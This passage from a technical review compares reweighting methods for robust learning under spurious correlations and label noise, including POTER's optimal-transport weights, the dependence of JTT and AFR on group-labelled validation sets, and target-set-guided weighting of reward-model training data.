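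*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (October 2026) sets weights using a measure of similarity instead of mistakes. Its method, POTER, takes a small held-out set with correct labels and recorded groups, and uses mainly the minority images as a reference. It then uses optimal transport to match training images to reference images with the same label, minimizing the total squared distance between their features in a pretrained network. The solution gives each training image i a number fᵢ, which measures how much this total would rise if that image counted slightly more. The image's weight is proportional to e^(−fᵢ/τ), where τ controls how uneven the weights are.

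A landbird mislabelled as a waterbird gets a low weight because it is compared with real waterbirds on land, and its features are far from theirs despite the shared background. The researchers flipped training labels at random and measured worst-group accuracy. KNN-RAD, which extends the method of Stromberg and colleagues, first corrects labels using each example's nearest neighbours.

| Data | Method | No added noise | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
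| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| Waterbirds | AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
| Waterbirds | KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| Waterbirds | POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 89.3% | 66.9% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| CelebA | AFR | 80.9% | 69.4% | 67.7% | 58.8% |
| CelebA | KNN-RAD | 83.9% | 80.0% | 78.1% | 70.2% |
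| CelebA | POTER | 90.4% | 87.6% | 82.8% | 78.2% |

When the researchers flipped labels only in the minority groups, neighbours became misleading. With 60% of those labels wrong, KNN-RAD fell to 7.5% on Waterbirds, while POTER reached 78.3%. POTER's robustness depends on correct labels in the held-out set and on pretrained features that distinguish the birds. It also cannot yet handle a held-out set that is missing a whole group.

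### The validation set has group labels after all

Calling JTT, AFR and POTER methods for unknown attributes is partly misleading, because all three use a held-out set with recorded groups, and someone has to know what the spurious attribute is to record it there. Their performance also depends heavily on these records. *Just Train Twice* reports that choosing settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered JTT's worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA, below the tuned ERM models on both. Learning from Failure fell even further, to 44.1% and 24.4%.

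The labelled validation set can be small. On Waterbirds, JTT kept its accuracy with a tenth of the validation images, or 119, but fell to 76.0% with a twentieth. With a twentieth, the two smallest groups have about seven images each, so one image changes a group's measured accuracy by 14 points. On CelebA, JTT kept its accuracy with a twentieth. AFR has fewer settings to choose, and on Waterbirds it achieved nearly its full improvement with five labelled images. Last-layer retraining on the same five images did worse than ERM, because it has to train on them, not just use them to compare models.

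Another option is to use the inferred groups to choose settings. In the digit experiment of Chen and colleagues, this worked as well as choosing on shifted data when the strata met both criteria, but EIIL scored nearly 13 points lower. Poorly inferred groups therefore harm both the weights and the choice of model. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) corrects the predictions instead of the weights. It divides the estimated probability of each label–attribute pair, given the input, by that pair's frequency in the training data. The label part of the resulting classifier maximises a lower bound on accuracy with all groups counted equally.

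Kumar's procedure uses no group labels at any stage and has no stopping time to choose. But Kumar did not vary the strength of the blur, and someone applying the method to new data would have no obvious way to set it without group labels.

### Weights guided by a small target set

If a small trusted set is needed anyway, it can determine the weights directly. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) do this in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* by repeatedly adjusting the weights to lower the trained model's loss on that set. Holstege and colleagues searched for group weights in much the same way, but this method gives every example its own weight and doesn't require anyone to name an attribute.

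They tested this on reward models, which score a language model's answers and learn from pairs in which a person preferred one answer to the other. The training data were 155,577 such pairs from a public website, and the target set was 6,796 pairs from science, mathematics and coding. Weighting lowered log loss from 0.6631 to 0.5572 on separate pairs from the same fields. Assigning each answer a 50% chance would give a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model had learned very little about these fields.

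Learning a weight for every example takes a lot of compute, so Driss and colleagues also learned a formula that computes the weight from a summary of the text. Weights from a model with 0.5 billion parameters still helped in training models with up to 7 billion, and the formula worked on examples that were not used to learn it.

The experiments had no recorded spurious attribute, so they do not show how far such weights reduce reliance on one. The paper's theory comes closer to that question by analyzing a linear regression in which the training labels are slightly wrong whenever an irrelevant feature is positive. These errors make the model rely on irrelevant features. Training on all the data and then fine-tuning on a few target examples never fully removes this reliance. Choosing training examples by their effect on the target loss removes it as the training data grow, even with only four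 target examples, if the search finds the best subset.

A poor selection rule can also create a spurious correlation. When the researchers used older scoring methods to keep only a small fraction of the pairs, the preferred answers in that fraction tended to be the longer ones. They suspect the reward model then learned to use length as a shortcut, which would explain why its loss rose sharply.

The target set replaces the recorded attribute, so it has to be free of the spurious correlation. If nearly all the waterbirds in it were on water, weights that lowered the loss on this set would train the model to rely on the background.
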